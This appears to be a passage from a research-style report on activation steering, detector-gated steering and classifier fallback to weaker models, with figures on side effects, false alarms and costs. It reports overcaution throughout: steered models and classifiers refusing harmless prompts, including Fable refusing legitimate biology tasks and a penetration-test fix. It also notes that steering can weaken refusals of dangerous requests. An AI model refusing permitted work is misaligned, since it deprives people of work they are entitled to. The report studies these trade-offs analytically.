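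The argument assumes that steering acts like random noise on the right and wrong answers to an unrelated question. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against this. It compared 23 methods, including prompting and retraining, on two sizes of Gemma 2. Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests, and steering the opposite way removed or reversed the improvement. Random noise would not do that. If the effect depends on the particular direction, steering could help or hurt in proportion to its strength from the start, and a developer could not assume that weak steering does almost no harm.

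The evidence is more consistent at higher strengths. Yang and colleagues found that side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, raising the feature from 10 to 12 caught only 5 more unsafe prompts in every 100 but lowered scores by another 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K. *Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes that this happens because training exposes a model to only a limited region of possible activations. A small push keeps the activation within or near that region, while a large one moves it outside, where the later layers were not trained to process it.

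*Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) reports that as steering strength increased, models summarising text first invented facts that suited the steering, such as cheerful details that were not in the original, and then repeated words associated with the direction. The invented facts may be worse for a user who doesn't know that a false alarm has occurred, because a fluent summary containing one looks normal.

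### Layers and long answers

The same steering can do more damage in some layers than in others. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) steered small open models from English into Chinese and mapped how often they repeated themselves. Strong steering in the later layers caused the most repetition in Qwen 3.5 2B and Granite 4.1 8B, while Llama 3.1 8B became unstable from the middle layers onwards. A model could switch to Chinese as intended and still write repetitive text.

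In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) gave two models personas, such as humorous or malicious ones, by steering only three attention heads, which are small components that carry information between tokens. This damaged the text much less than steering a layer's full activations. They also found that amplifying a trait ruined the text at lower steering strengths than suppressing it did, which is a concern for steering that adds refusal.

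Damage can also build up over a long answer. A model stores its activations for earlier tokens and uses them when writing each new one. *VERS* (2026) explains that steered activations stay in that record, so by the end of a long answer the model may depend on thousands of altered entries. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), models wrote long stories by repeatedly continuing their own text, and incoherence rose most when steering was constant.

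This deterioration is avoidable, at least for some purposes. The *VERS* experiments steered a reasoning model only at paragraph breaks, to make it express less doubt. Across 789 answers totalling 1.93 million tokens, the altered record barely changed the probabilities of later tokens, and repetition did not increase. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three methods, and in one set of ten-turn conversations, SwFC gradually lost coherence while the other two did not.

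### Why exam scores can miss the damage

Izawa and colleagues found that MMLU scores moved by no more than 0.5% for five of their six personas, even at strengths that badly degraded the models' ordinary writing. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, so there is no long text in which errors could accumulate, and the score changes only if steering alters which letter the model rates highest. Although a large drop like the one in Phi-3 Mini is good evidence of damage, a steady score is therefore poor evidence that there is none. This weakens the reassuring result on reasoning from Siu and colleagues, which rests largely on multiple-choice questions.

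A better test is to have the model write. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) asked two Llama models to explain their reasoning before answering 171 MMLU questions. They steered the models with Auto Steer, a tool that chooses features from a plain description such as "be funny", and tried 14 descriptions.

| Model | Condition | Accuracy | Coherence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
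| Llama 3.1 8B | No steering | 64.1% | 4.57 |
| | Instruction in the prompt | 66.2% | 4.63 |
| | Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No steering | 85.5% | 4.95 |
| | Instruction in the prompt | 86.9% | 4.95 |
| | Auto Steer | 73.4% | 3.89 |

Some of the lost accuracy came from answers that the researchers marked wrong for not following the required format. A reader might still have found the right answer in those replies, but the drop in coherence shows that the text itself was worse.

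Automatic measures of fluency can also miss part of the loss. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B away from toxic language while it answered ordinary instructions. Steering every token raised the text's perplexity (how improbable a language model finds it) from 23.0 to 48.6, and repeated three-word sequences rose from 1% to 12%. Two AI judges preferred the steered answers only 38% and 40% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Steering a fifth of the tokens brought perplexity down to 27.2 and repetition to 3%, close to the unsteered levels, but the judges' preferences hardly changed, at 40% and 42%.

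Tests in English can understate the loss for users of other languages. On Gemma 2 2B, Yang and colleagues found that 11 of 13 methods (including some based on prompting and retraining) made answers stray further from the question when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. The standard method of subtracting averages reduced fluency by 0.58 points in these languages, compared with 0.26 in English, on a scale from 0 to 2.

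### The case for steering

Steering takes little compute and doesn't require retraining the model, which would take longer and affect every answer. A developer can change its strength at any time, switch it off, or limit it to flagged requests.

The obvious alternative to steering is an instruction in the prompt, which is just as easy to reverse. Yang and colleagues found that the best steering methods could push the target behaviour further than prompting did, but every method that did so caused more side effects. Those side effects may be acceptable when the aim is to stop a dangerous answer. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, a safety instruction left Phi-3 Mini's exam scores almost unchanged but raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts only to 69.5%, compared with 90.7% under the milder steering. The instruction caused fewer refusals of harmless prompts than steering did on WildGuard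 (18.1% against 40.6%) but more on XSTest (55.2% against 36.4%).

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found that steering can also reduce over-refusal without harming general abilities. But both that study and *Steering Externalities* found that steering for harmless aims can make it easier to get around a model's refusals of dangerous requests.

Nearly all the figures here come from open models with between 2 and 13 billion parameters, far smaller and less capable than the leading commercial systems. These include the results on Phi-3 Mini, the side effects that Siu, Ong and Yang measured, and the strength curves from Wolf and colleagues. Steering seems to damage larger models less. Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 12 points on the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 18 on the 8-billion one, and *Beyond Multiple Choice* also found larger models more robust. Evidence from commercial models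 is scarce. Sprejer and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now long superseded, which found unpredictable side effects and a loss of coherence at extreme strengths. Today's largest models may therefore show the same kinds of damage, though probably not at the same percentages.

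## Steering only when a detector fires

Most requests give a developer no reason to steer the model. Steering only when a detector fires limits the side effects to the requests it flags. Published tests show much more about how often false alarms occur than about how badly the steering they trigger damages the answer.

### Conditional activation steering

The best-known method is CAST, which Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. It uses two directions. The condition direction, c, represents the kind of request that should trigger steering, and the behaviour direction represents refusal. As the model reads the prompt, CAST takes the activation h at one layer and follows three steps:

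1. It projects h onto c, which keeps only the part of h that lies along c.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity between h and that projection. The result is close to 1 if h lies almost entirely along c, and close to 0 if hardly any of it does.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, it adds a multiple of the refusal direction at chosen layers. Otherwise it changes nothing.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (3, 4), and the condition direction were (1, 0). The projection would be (3, 0) and the similarity 3/5, or 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 would trigger steering. (This example leaves out the squashing function that Lee and colleagues apply to the projection.) Workable thresholds range from 0 to 0.1 for one model and from 0.4 to 0.6 for another. At some layers, harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones, so CAST steers there when the score is below the threshold.

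CAST checks the condition only once, on the prompt. If the condition is met, it adds the refusal direction at every step of the answer, so one misjudged prompt affects the whole reply.

To find the condition direction, the researchers compared 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. They then tested seven models on 450 other harmful prompts and 500 other Alpaca instructions. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused:

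| Model | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, always steered | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, no steering | Harmless, always steered | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
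| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

These figures don't show directly how often the gate fired on harmless prompts, but they allow an estimate. If the flagged prompts respond to steering as harmless prompts do on average, then:

share flagged = (CAST − no steering) / (always steered − no steering)

For Zephyr that is 6.6 / 94.6, or about 7%. The other models range from 0.3% for the larger Qwen, where CAST added a single refusal in 500 prompts, to 2.6% for Danube. Counting refusals can miss some of the harm. Constant steering made Danube refuse fewer than half of the harmless prompts, so perhaps half of its false alarms led to a steered answer of unknown quality, which counts as a success.

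The harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training examples, and few would have been near a sensitive topic. Schwarz's probes, trained on a similar mix, flagged most harmless requests that shared a topic with a harmful one. CAST could have the same weakness, and this test would not reveal it. Some of the training labels were also strict. One request labeled harmful was to describe why a company's president is foolish.

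### Deciding token by token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) replace the on-off switch with a dial in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, or DSAS. At each layer, a small classifier gives every token a score g between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles unwanted text, such as toxic language. The method then blends the two versions of the activation:

new activation = (1 − g) × original + g × steered

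A token with a score of 0.02 gets 2% of the full change. Without a threshold, there is no clear distinction between a false alarm and a correct pass, and any harmless token can be changed slightly.

On Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary steering cut a toxicity score from 29.4% to 14.2%, and adding DSAS cut it to 9.8%. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 74.2% to about 73.0% in both cases. The losses are similar partly because the researchers looked for the lowest toxicity each method could reach within the same limits on lost ability, so the benefit of DSAS appeared as lower toxicity rather than higher accuracy. CAST reached 11.1% on this model with no loss on MMLU, but on Gemma 2 2B it left toxicity at 14.1%, compared with 3.5% for DSAS.

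In a demonstration, the researchers steered a model away from bananas, a harmless stand-in for toxic content, and gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. With two of the three ordinary steering methods, the model began writing computer code. With DSAS it continued the story, even though the researchers had doubled the overall strength. A developer who trusts a gate can steer harder, but each remaining false alarm may then do more damage. If the loss grows with the square of the strength, as Wolf and colleagues argue, doubling the strength would quadruple the loss.

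The two methods that stayed coherent in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* also treat each token separately. They measure how far the token's activation extends along a direction for honesty or compassion, and change it only if the result falls below a boundary. Steer-to-Target-Projection moves the activation to a fixed value typical of honest or compassionate answers. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection, at its basic strength, reflects it across the boundary. If the boundary is 2 and the target is 5, a token at 1.9 moves to 5 under the first method but only to 2.1 under the second, so a borderline false alarm causes a much smaller change with Steer-to-Mirror-Projection.

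On Llama 3.3 70B, tokens from MMLU and from AlpacaEval, a test of everyday instructions, fell around or below the honesty boundary although nothing in them was dishonest. The target method lowered the model's general performance, while the mirror method preserved it best of the three methods tested. On Qwen3.6 27B, the target method also preserved general performance. The study's long conversations provide less evidence about false alarms, because the model was under a malicious instruction to be dishonest or dismissive throughout, so steering was supposed to act.

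*GAPS* adds a check after CAST or DSAS has decided to steer. It changes a number in the activation only if that number's value is more typical of unwanted text than of wanted text. Adding this check to DSAS cut the toxicity rate on Gemma 3 4B from 3.52% to 0.48%, within a fixed limit on lost ability. The check could also reduce the damage from each false alarm, since steering would change fewer numbers. But a harmless request that wrongly triggers CAST or DSAS probably produces many values typical of unwanted text, so the check may be least effective for these requests.

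### Acting when a learned feature is active

O'Brien and colleagues held a feature at a fixed value on every input. A developer can instead change a feature only when it is already active. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tried this with biology features in a small Gemma model, to make it worse at answering questions about dangerous biology. One representative feature responds to text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation, so a question about natural selection in giraffes would very likely have activated it.

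Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, describe a method that checks the whole input before acting. It calculates the share of tokens on which any of the selected features is active. If that share passes a threshold, it sets all the selected features to a large negative value at every token. The researchers chose the threshold so that about 5% of ordinary Wikipedia passages would exceed it.

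The test used only questions that Gemma 2 2B had answered correctly with the options in every possible order, so its accuracy started at 100%. With the gate, accuracy fell to 29.6% on dangerous biology, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and to 99.3% on MMLU. Accuracy stayed at 100% in three of the four MMLU subjects (history, geography and computer science) and fell to 97.6% in human ageing, the subject closest to biology. The drop amounts to about two questions out of 305, so it only hints that the gate does more harm in subjects close to biology.

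The choice of subjects is a bigger problem, because neither test included the harmless subject on which its gate was most likely to misfire. The MMLU set for the biology gate contained no biology questions. For a second gate, aimed at cybersecurity, the researchers removed computer science and added biology. Leaving out questions that the model answered inconsistently may also hide damage to knowledge it holds less firmly.

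*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues, 2025) reports less reassuring results from simpler gates on a related model. Suppressing the selected biology features when they were active lowered accuracy on a set of MMLU questions from 57.1% to 55.2%. Using those features to trigger suppression of a different feature, linked to refusal, lowered it to 53.5%. A rival method that retrains the model caused no loss on these questions but left slightly more of the dangerous knowledge in place. Khoriaty and colleagues raised the activation threshold partly because they suspected false positives, but they didn't count them.

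### Steering every request one way or the other

Cao, Yang and Zhao (2025), in *SCANS*, use a detector to choose the direction of steering. Their method steers the model on every request, towards refusal if the detector classifies the request as harmful and away from refusal if it doesn't.

To classify a request, SCANS adds a positive reply such as "Sure" after it and measures how the activations change between the end of the request and the end of the reply. It then compares this change with the average change for known harmful requests. SCANS subtracts the refusal direction if the similarity is below a threshold and adds the direction otherwise.

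| Model | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.0% → 9.2% | 47.2% → 40.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 34.4% → 7.2% | 53.6% → 53.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 20.8% → 5.6% | 49.9% → 46.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 16.8% → 9.2% | 55.8% → 55.0% |

SCANS greatly reduced over-refusal in these old models, but Llama 2 7B lost 6.7 points on MMLU, the kind of loss that a gate is supposed to prevent. SCANS steers exam questions even when it correctly classifies them as harmless, so some of that loss may not come from detector errors.

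A misclassified benign request also does worse than it would under an ordinary gate, because the method steers it towards refusal instead of away from it. On Llama 2 7B, lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.60 raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 9.2% to 65.2%, which is more than the model refused without steering. Raising it to 0.80 instead cut them to 3.6%, but also cut refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from 93.5% to 71.0%. Cao and colleagues justify the 0.75 threshold with results from the same tests they use to evaluate the method, so 9.2% is probably somewhat optimistic.

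### What average scores hide

If a gate leaves unflagged requests exactly as they were, any fall in the average score on benign requests must come from the flagged ones:

average loss per flagged request = fall in the overall average / share flagged

If a detector fires on 1% of benign inputs and overall benign performance falls by 0.1 point, performance on the flagged inputs fell by 10 points on average. Even if steering replaced every flagged answer with nonsense, a model with 60% accuracy would still score 59.4%, so a benchmark result within one point of the original cannot rule this out.

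In one test, Muhamed and colleagues made a model forget some BBC news articles while trying to preserve its knowledge of others. They set the detector's threshold so that about 10% of the material to be preserved would exceed it. The model's score on preserved knowledge fell from 26.78 to 25.65, or 4.2%. If the detector also fired on 10% of the test questions and left the rest alone, the flagged questions lost an average of 11.3 points each, or about 42% of the original score. The actual share of flagged questions could be quite different, so researchers need to report it.

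Dividing by a small share also magnifies random error. In a test of 1,000 questions with 1% flagged, a 0.1-point drop is just one more wrong answer among the ten flagged questions. The formula doesn't apply to DSAS or SCANS, which can change answers that wouldn't count as flagged.

The main results for CAST, DSAS, *GAPS*, the target and mirror methods, the feature gates and SCANS are averages over whole test sets, with no separate score for benign inputs that the detector wrongly flagged. The detector in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* raised no false alarms on RWKV-6 or on 100 benign prompts given to a second model, Zamba2, so there were no such inputs to score.

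*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* comes closest to measuring the damage from false triggers directly. In the test mentioned earlier, steering a speech model at random moments made its answers worse. Steering at real interruptions left the model's score on a general conversation test unchanged within the margin of error (3.34 out of 5 before and 3.41 after), so that test alone would not have revealed the damage. Researchers could run a similar check on text models by forcing steering on benign requests, as in the paired design, and reporting results separately for the requests that the detector flagged.

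### When the detector and the direction share examples

Suppose a developer collects toxic examples mostly about politics and polite examples mostly about cooking. A detector trained on them may respond partly to politics, and a steering direction calculated from them will point partly away from politics. A polite question about an election could then set off a false alarm, and the steering would push the answer away from politics. If the direction came from examples balanced by topic, steering after the same false alarm would mostly push an already polite answer towards politeness, which should do less harm.

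Several of these methods carry that risk. The target and mirror methods take both their direction and their boundary from one honesty classifier, trained on 50 scenarios in which a model had to admit or conceal a failure. An exam question fits neither group, which may be why ordinary text landed on the wrong side of the boundary in Llama. *GAPS* calculates its checks from the same activations as its steering direction. DSAS uses the same toxic examples, only 32 of them, for both its classifier and its direction. CAST is less exposed because Lee and colleagues derived the refusal direction separately, from ordinary instructions followed by the opening words of refusals or helpful answers.

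Shared examples don't always make a method fragile. The honesty direction raised Llama's score on MASK, a separate test of honesty, from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method and 75.5% with the mirror method. It also made the model more honest in a game that rewards lying. So the direction still worked on unfamiliar material when the model was being dishonest, but these results don't show how often the detector would fire on unfamiliar material that was already honest.

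### The case for an imperfect gate

Defenders of gated steering can argue that even a poor gate is better than steering every request. If the direction and strength are the same, flagged requests fare no worse than they would under constant steering, and the rest are not steered. So an on-off gate cannot do more total harm to benign requests than constant steering, unless steering would have improved the answers that the gate leaves alone. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues make a similar point about DSAS, which falls back to ordinary steering if its classifier is no better than chance.

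Two tests support steering only when a detector fires. In Lee and colleagues' test, constant steering made the models refuse between 46% and 99% of harmless prompts, and CAST, their conditional method, reduced this to between 2% and 7%. Muhamed and colleagues compared their gate with a version that changed features without first judging the whole input. At high strengths, the ungated version lowered MMLU accuracy, while the gated one kept it above 99%.

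The gate misses some dangerous requests. With CAST, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful prompts, compared with 98.0% under constant steering, so 66 more of the 450 got through. Few developers would consider constant steering at that strength, since it makes a model nearly useless. Their realistic alternatives include retraining, an instruction in the prompt, and a detector that returns a refusal message. For a user whose harmless request is flagged, the detector would be almost the same as CAST, which is meant to make the model refuse. Gated steering has more to offer when the steered answer can still be useful, as when a developer wants politer or more honest text. In those cases a count of refusals measures almost none of the loss, and someone has to compare the answers with and without steering.

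## Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

Fallback changes which model writes the answer, without altering the model's activations. The user usually gets a complete and fluent reply, which may be as good as the stronger model's would have been. But the weaker model may make mistakes the stronger one would have avoided, and switching partway through a job can lose work the stronger model had already done.

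### How Claude handles a flagged request

Classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic wants them to catch offensive cybersecurity, much of dual-use biology, a few tasks in building advanced language models, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by extracting its reasoning. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) named Opus 4.8 as the model that would answer flagged requests. Anthropic now sends flagged biology and chemistry requests to the newer Opus 5, but still sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

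A single false alarm can do more harm than a refusal, because a conversation in the company's apps stays on Opus until the user switches back. Suppose the classifier fires by mistake on the fifth message of a 20-message conversation, and Opus's answers are a tenth less useful than Fable's. If the user never switches back, Opus writes the last 16 answers, and the user loses the equivalent of 1.6 Fable answers. With a refusal, the user would have lost one answer, and Fable would have written the other 15. Switching back at once avoids most of this loss, as long as the old message doesn't set off the classifier again.

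Opus has its own safety checks, so it may also block the request. The user can then edit the message and try again. People doing defensive security work can also apply to a programme that loosens the restrictions on Opus.

Developers who connect their own programs to Fable get a refusal by default when a request is flagged. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the program receives an ordinary response with a code that marks it as a refusal, usually with the category of the block. The developer can ask Anthropic's servers to retry the request on whichever model Anthropic recommends for that category, or name up to three models to try in order.

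Every request must include the setting that allows fallback to a weaker model. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns that the code behind a retry button often builds its own request and can leave the setting out. When several AI agents share a job, each agent's requests need the setting, and only the agent whose request is blocked moves to the weaker model.

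Even when a developer has set up a fallback, the refusal stands if the second model is overloaded or the developer has reached its usage limit. This could hurt a company most when it is busiest, because a burst of false alarms sends extra traffic to a model for which it may have reserved little capacity. Requests that seem to ask for the model's private reasoning have no recommended fallback, so the developer has to reword them.

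After a successful fallback, Anthropic's servers keep a record for about an hour of which model answered, and they send later requests in that conversation straight to it. This avoids paying for attempts that would probably fail. But if the conversation moves to an unrelated subject, the weaker model may keep answering when there is no safety reason for it to.

### Blocks partway through an answer

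A classifier can fire before the model starts its answer or partway through it. If the developer is streaming the answer, a few words at a time, Opus continues from where Fable stopped. If the developer asked for the whole answer at once, Opus starts again without seeing Fable's partial text. A developer with no fallback model gets an unfinished answer, which Anthropic advises discarding.

Even when Opus continues from Fable's text, it doesn't receive Fable's reasoning. Claude models record their reasoning separately from their answers, and Anthropic's system removes Fable's record because the Opus models that take over cannot read it. In a long job, Opus has the commands Fable ran in earlier steps and their results, but not the reasoning behind them. It may have to work out the plan again or may follow a different one.

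LatchBio, which makes software for analysing biological data, provides the best evidence on when these interruptions happen. It ran Fable 5.1 on all its benchmarks when the model came out in September 2026 and recorded 10,552 attempts at tasks. On tests of dangerous biology, most refusals came almost immediately, which suggests that the request itself set off the classifier. On the other tests, most came after the model had started its analysis. The median attempt of this kind had produced about 1,900 tokens of output and run four commands before the block.

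In 40% of these interrupted attempts, the model had opened a file in a format that biologists use for measurements of individual cells. LatchBio suspects that the raw data contributed to the blocks. If so, a scientist could not avoid them by rewording the request, because the data would still be there.

Losing four commands wastes little work, but half of the interrupted attempts had produced more than the median amount of output. Fable 5.1 also refused all of LatchBio's long tasks. Without fallback to a weaker model, a scientist running such a task would have got no result, even if the early steps had gone well.

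### What the user pays

When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic charged nothing for a request that a classifier blocked before the model wrote anything. By September 2026, it was charging for such requests in three categories: biology, development of advanced language models, and extraction of the model's reasoning. The company says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that its false-alarm rates are lowest in these categories. Cybersecurity requests blocked before any output remain free.

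People who send long documents may notice the charge. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, so a biologist who submitted 200,000 tokens of research papers would pay $2 for an empty response. Anthropic's low false-alarm rate for biology may leave out such cases, because the company's own rules may not count blocking a harmless question about drug design as an error.

When a block interrupts an answer, Anthropic charges for the input and any output already written, in every category. In LatchBio's typical case, the 1,900 tokens of output are a small part of the cost, at about 10 cents ($50 per million tokens). The user's time and the processing of long files could easily be worth more.

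Opus's answer costs extra, at Opus's rates. Switching models can also make the input more expensive, because AI companies charge less for text that a model has already processed and stored. Opus has no stored copy of a conversation that began with Fable, so it would normally have to process and store all of it at 1.25 or 2 times the usual input price. Bricken and colleagues explain that Anthropic instead charges a tenth of the usual price for whatever Fable had already stored. For 200,000 stored tokens on Opus 4.8, which costs $5 per million input tokens, that is $0.10 instead of $1.25 or $2. Anthropic applies the discount automatically when its servers perform the fallback, but developers who write their own retry code have to claim it.

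### How OpenAI treats flagged requests and accounts

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes sending some high-risk cybersecurity traffic to a less capable model. A two-stage monitor first searched broadly for cybersecurity content, then used a classifier that reasoned about what the search had found.

OpenAI also recorded strikes against accounts and passed some of them to expert reviewers. People who often used the model for high-risk dual-use work had to verify their identity to keep access to its advanced abilities. A user's history could therefore affect their access as much as their current request.

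OpenAI introduced a different process for GPT-5.6. In Codex, its programming tool, a flagged request waits while an additional automated check runs. If the answer passes, the original model continues, so the false alarm only delays the user. If it doesn't, the user gets a message that the content can't be shown. During the wait, the user may also be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI leaves that choice to the user, whereas Anthropic's apps switch models by default.

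If an account sends many requests that OpenAI's systems identify as risky, all its requests to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models may go through the additional check for a time, whatever their subject. New activity that looks risky extends this period, so a security researcher who works on similar problems every day might stay under these checks for months. OpenAI planned to apply this across ChatGPT and Codex, so activity in one could slow down the other.

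Developers can lose access altogether. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers models that the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity ability. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend access, and it mentions a seven-day period in which the developer can appeal. If a company gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without these identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation.

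Suppose a company has 1,000 users who each send 20 requests a day, and it provides no identifiers for them. A mistaken seven-day suspension would block 140,000 requests. None of them would count in a false-alarm rate, because the detector flagged other requests.

Judging accounts as well as requests can help catch an attacker who spreads a harmful project over many requests that each look innocent, and a threshold based on accumulated activity can ignore a single mistaken flag. But false alarms are much more common near guarded topics, so honest security professionals are likely to collect them quickly. Few honest people would collect enough to reach the threshold if false alarms were spread randomly across users.

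### How far apart the two models are

The loss from a fallback has several parts:

loss per false alarm = (usefulness of the stronger model's answer − usefulness of the fallback model's answer) + lost progress + delay + extra charges

Without a fallback, the user gets no answer and loses its full value. If a weaker model answers instead, the user loses only the difference in quality between its answer and the stronger model's. That difference is zero when both models would have answered equally well, and negative when the model that is weaker overall is better at the task.

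Anthropic sends biology requests to Opus 5 because that model is less capable in biology and would be less useful to someone developing a weapon. If Opus 5 were equally good at dangerous biology, this fallback would protect nobody unless Opus 5's own safeguards intervened. Many harmless requests, such as explaining natural selection in giraffes, don't need the abilities Anthropic wants to withhold, so either model can answer them. But a vaccine researcher may need almost exactly those abilities, so the loss is greatest for professionals whose work is closest to dangerous biology.

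Sending flagged requests to a weaker model may reduce performance only slightly on everyday work. Tessl, which sells tools for AI agents, found that Fable 5 averaged 92.9 and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0 on the 917 tasks that both completed. Tessl left out 26 tasks, fewer than 3% of the total, that Fable refused and Opus finished. Counting those as zeros would lower Fable's average to about 90.3. If Opus did as well on those tasks as on the others, its own average would still be 92.0, higher than Fable's, and handing it the tasks Fable refused would bring the combined average back to about 92.9.

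The choice of fallback model can matter more than the choice to have one. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular framework for building websites, tested 17 models on programming tasks:

| Stronger model | Fallback model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1: 92% | Opus 5: 92% | 0 points |
| Fable 5.1: 92% | Opus 4.8: 79% | 13 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: 84% | GPT-5.6 Luna: 73% | 11 points |

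A programming request is most likely to set off the cybersecurity classifier, which sends it to Opus 4.8. On tasks like these, Opus 4.8 would score about 13 points lower than Fable on average, while Opus 5 would do as well as Fable. Each model attempted each task only three times, so these differences are approximate.

The same test includes a likely false alarm. Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a task worded like the report of a penetration test, in which a company pays someone to look for weaknesses in its systems. Fable 5.1 read the same report and fixed every weakness it listed.

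Opus 5 sometimes does better than Fable. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a 2026 article in The Batch, reports that Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on two tests of office work and one of reasoning about images. Snorkel AI, a company that builds data and tests for AI, found Opus 6.2 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on a shared set of tasks. Opus solved 67% of the tasks that involved managing the components a program depends on, and Fable solved 18%, but Fable was ahead in debugging. Part of Fable's deficit came from runs that timed out after it had trouble writing large files, though the work in those runs was usually close to correct.

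LatchBio describes several biology tasks on which Fable 5.1 succeeded and Opus 5 failed. In one, programs had reported different numbers of missing stretches in a person's DNA. Fable counted only the stretches that at least two programs had found, while Opus counted every stretch that any program had reported and got far too many. In another, Opus miscalculated how common a mutation was because it overlooked that the DNA in question, unlike most human DNA, doesn't come in pairs. These examples show that a fallback answer can contain a plausible number that is badly wrong, but they don't show how often Opus makes such errors, because LatchBio picked them to illustrate Fable's strengths.

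Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 that the model's lead over Anthropic's other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex. Longer tasks also give a classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. The tasks most likely to trigger a false alarm are therefore often the ones where switching to a weaker model does the most harm, so multiplying the average false-alarm rate by the average difference between the models will understate the total harm.

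### Scoring a model with and without its fallback

In the tests reported in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Opus 4.8 took over whenever Fable 5 refused a task. Together, the two models correctly answered 93.18% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, when Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, the score dropped to 55.56% and the model fell from second place to 94th.

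Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) repeats the comparison with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. The last column of this table gives the most that fallback could have cost, on the assumption that Fable would have solved every task that the fallback got wrong:

| Test | Score with fallback | Score with fallbacks counted as failures | Most that fallback could have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (Fable 5) | 93.18% | 55.56% | 6.8 points |
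| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Fable 5.1) | 85.02% | 79.03% | 2.6 points |
| SRE Bench (Fable 5.1) | 22.90% | 10.69% | 62.2 points |

A developer who doesn't set up fallback would lose 37.6 points on GPQA Diamond, the difference between the two scores, or about two in five of the correct answers. The loss is much smaller for a developer who has fallback, because Opus 4.8 correctly answered most of the questions passed to it. With fallback, only 6.8% of all answers were wrong, so Fable 5 without its safeguards could have scored at most 6.8 points higher.

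The calculation is similar for Terminal-Bench, where models perform tasks by typing commands. Fallback helped with 23 of 267 tasks, and the two scores imply that 16 of these succeeded. Fable 5.1 could have solved at most seven more by itself, or 2.6% of the total.

On SRE Bench, fallback was involved in 195 of 262 tasks, so the upper limit is too high to be useful. The scores imply that 32 of those 195 tasks (16%) succeeded, compared with 28 of the 67 tasks (42%) that Fable 5.1 handled alone. If Fable would also have passed 42% of the flagged tasks, the safeguards lowered its score by about 19 points, even with fallback on. If the flagged tasks were much harder, the loss could be close to zero.

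This effect nearly disappears in overall averages. Counting fallbacks as failures lowered Fable 5.1's score on the Vals Index, which combines several tests, by only about one point. It lowered Fable 5's score by 0.2 points on the index, but by more than 37 points on GPQA Diamond.

All these results are for Fable 5 and 5.1. Anthropic kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, so benign requests can still trigger fallback. But the size of the loss will depend on how Fable 5.2 compares with its fallback models and how often its classifiers fire.

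### Were the diverted tasks harder?

The same question arises for Agents' Last Exam. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's own results gave some reason to think the diverted tasks were easier.

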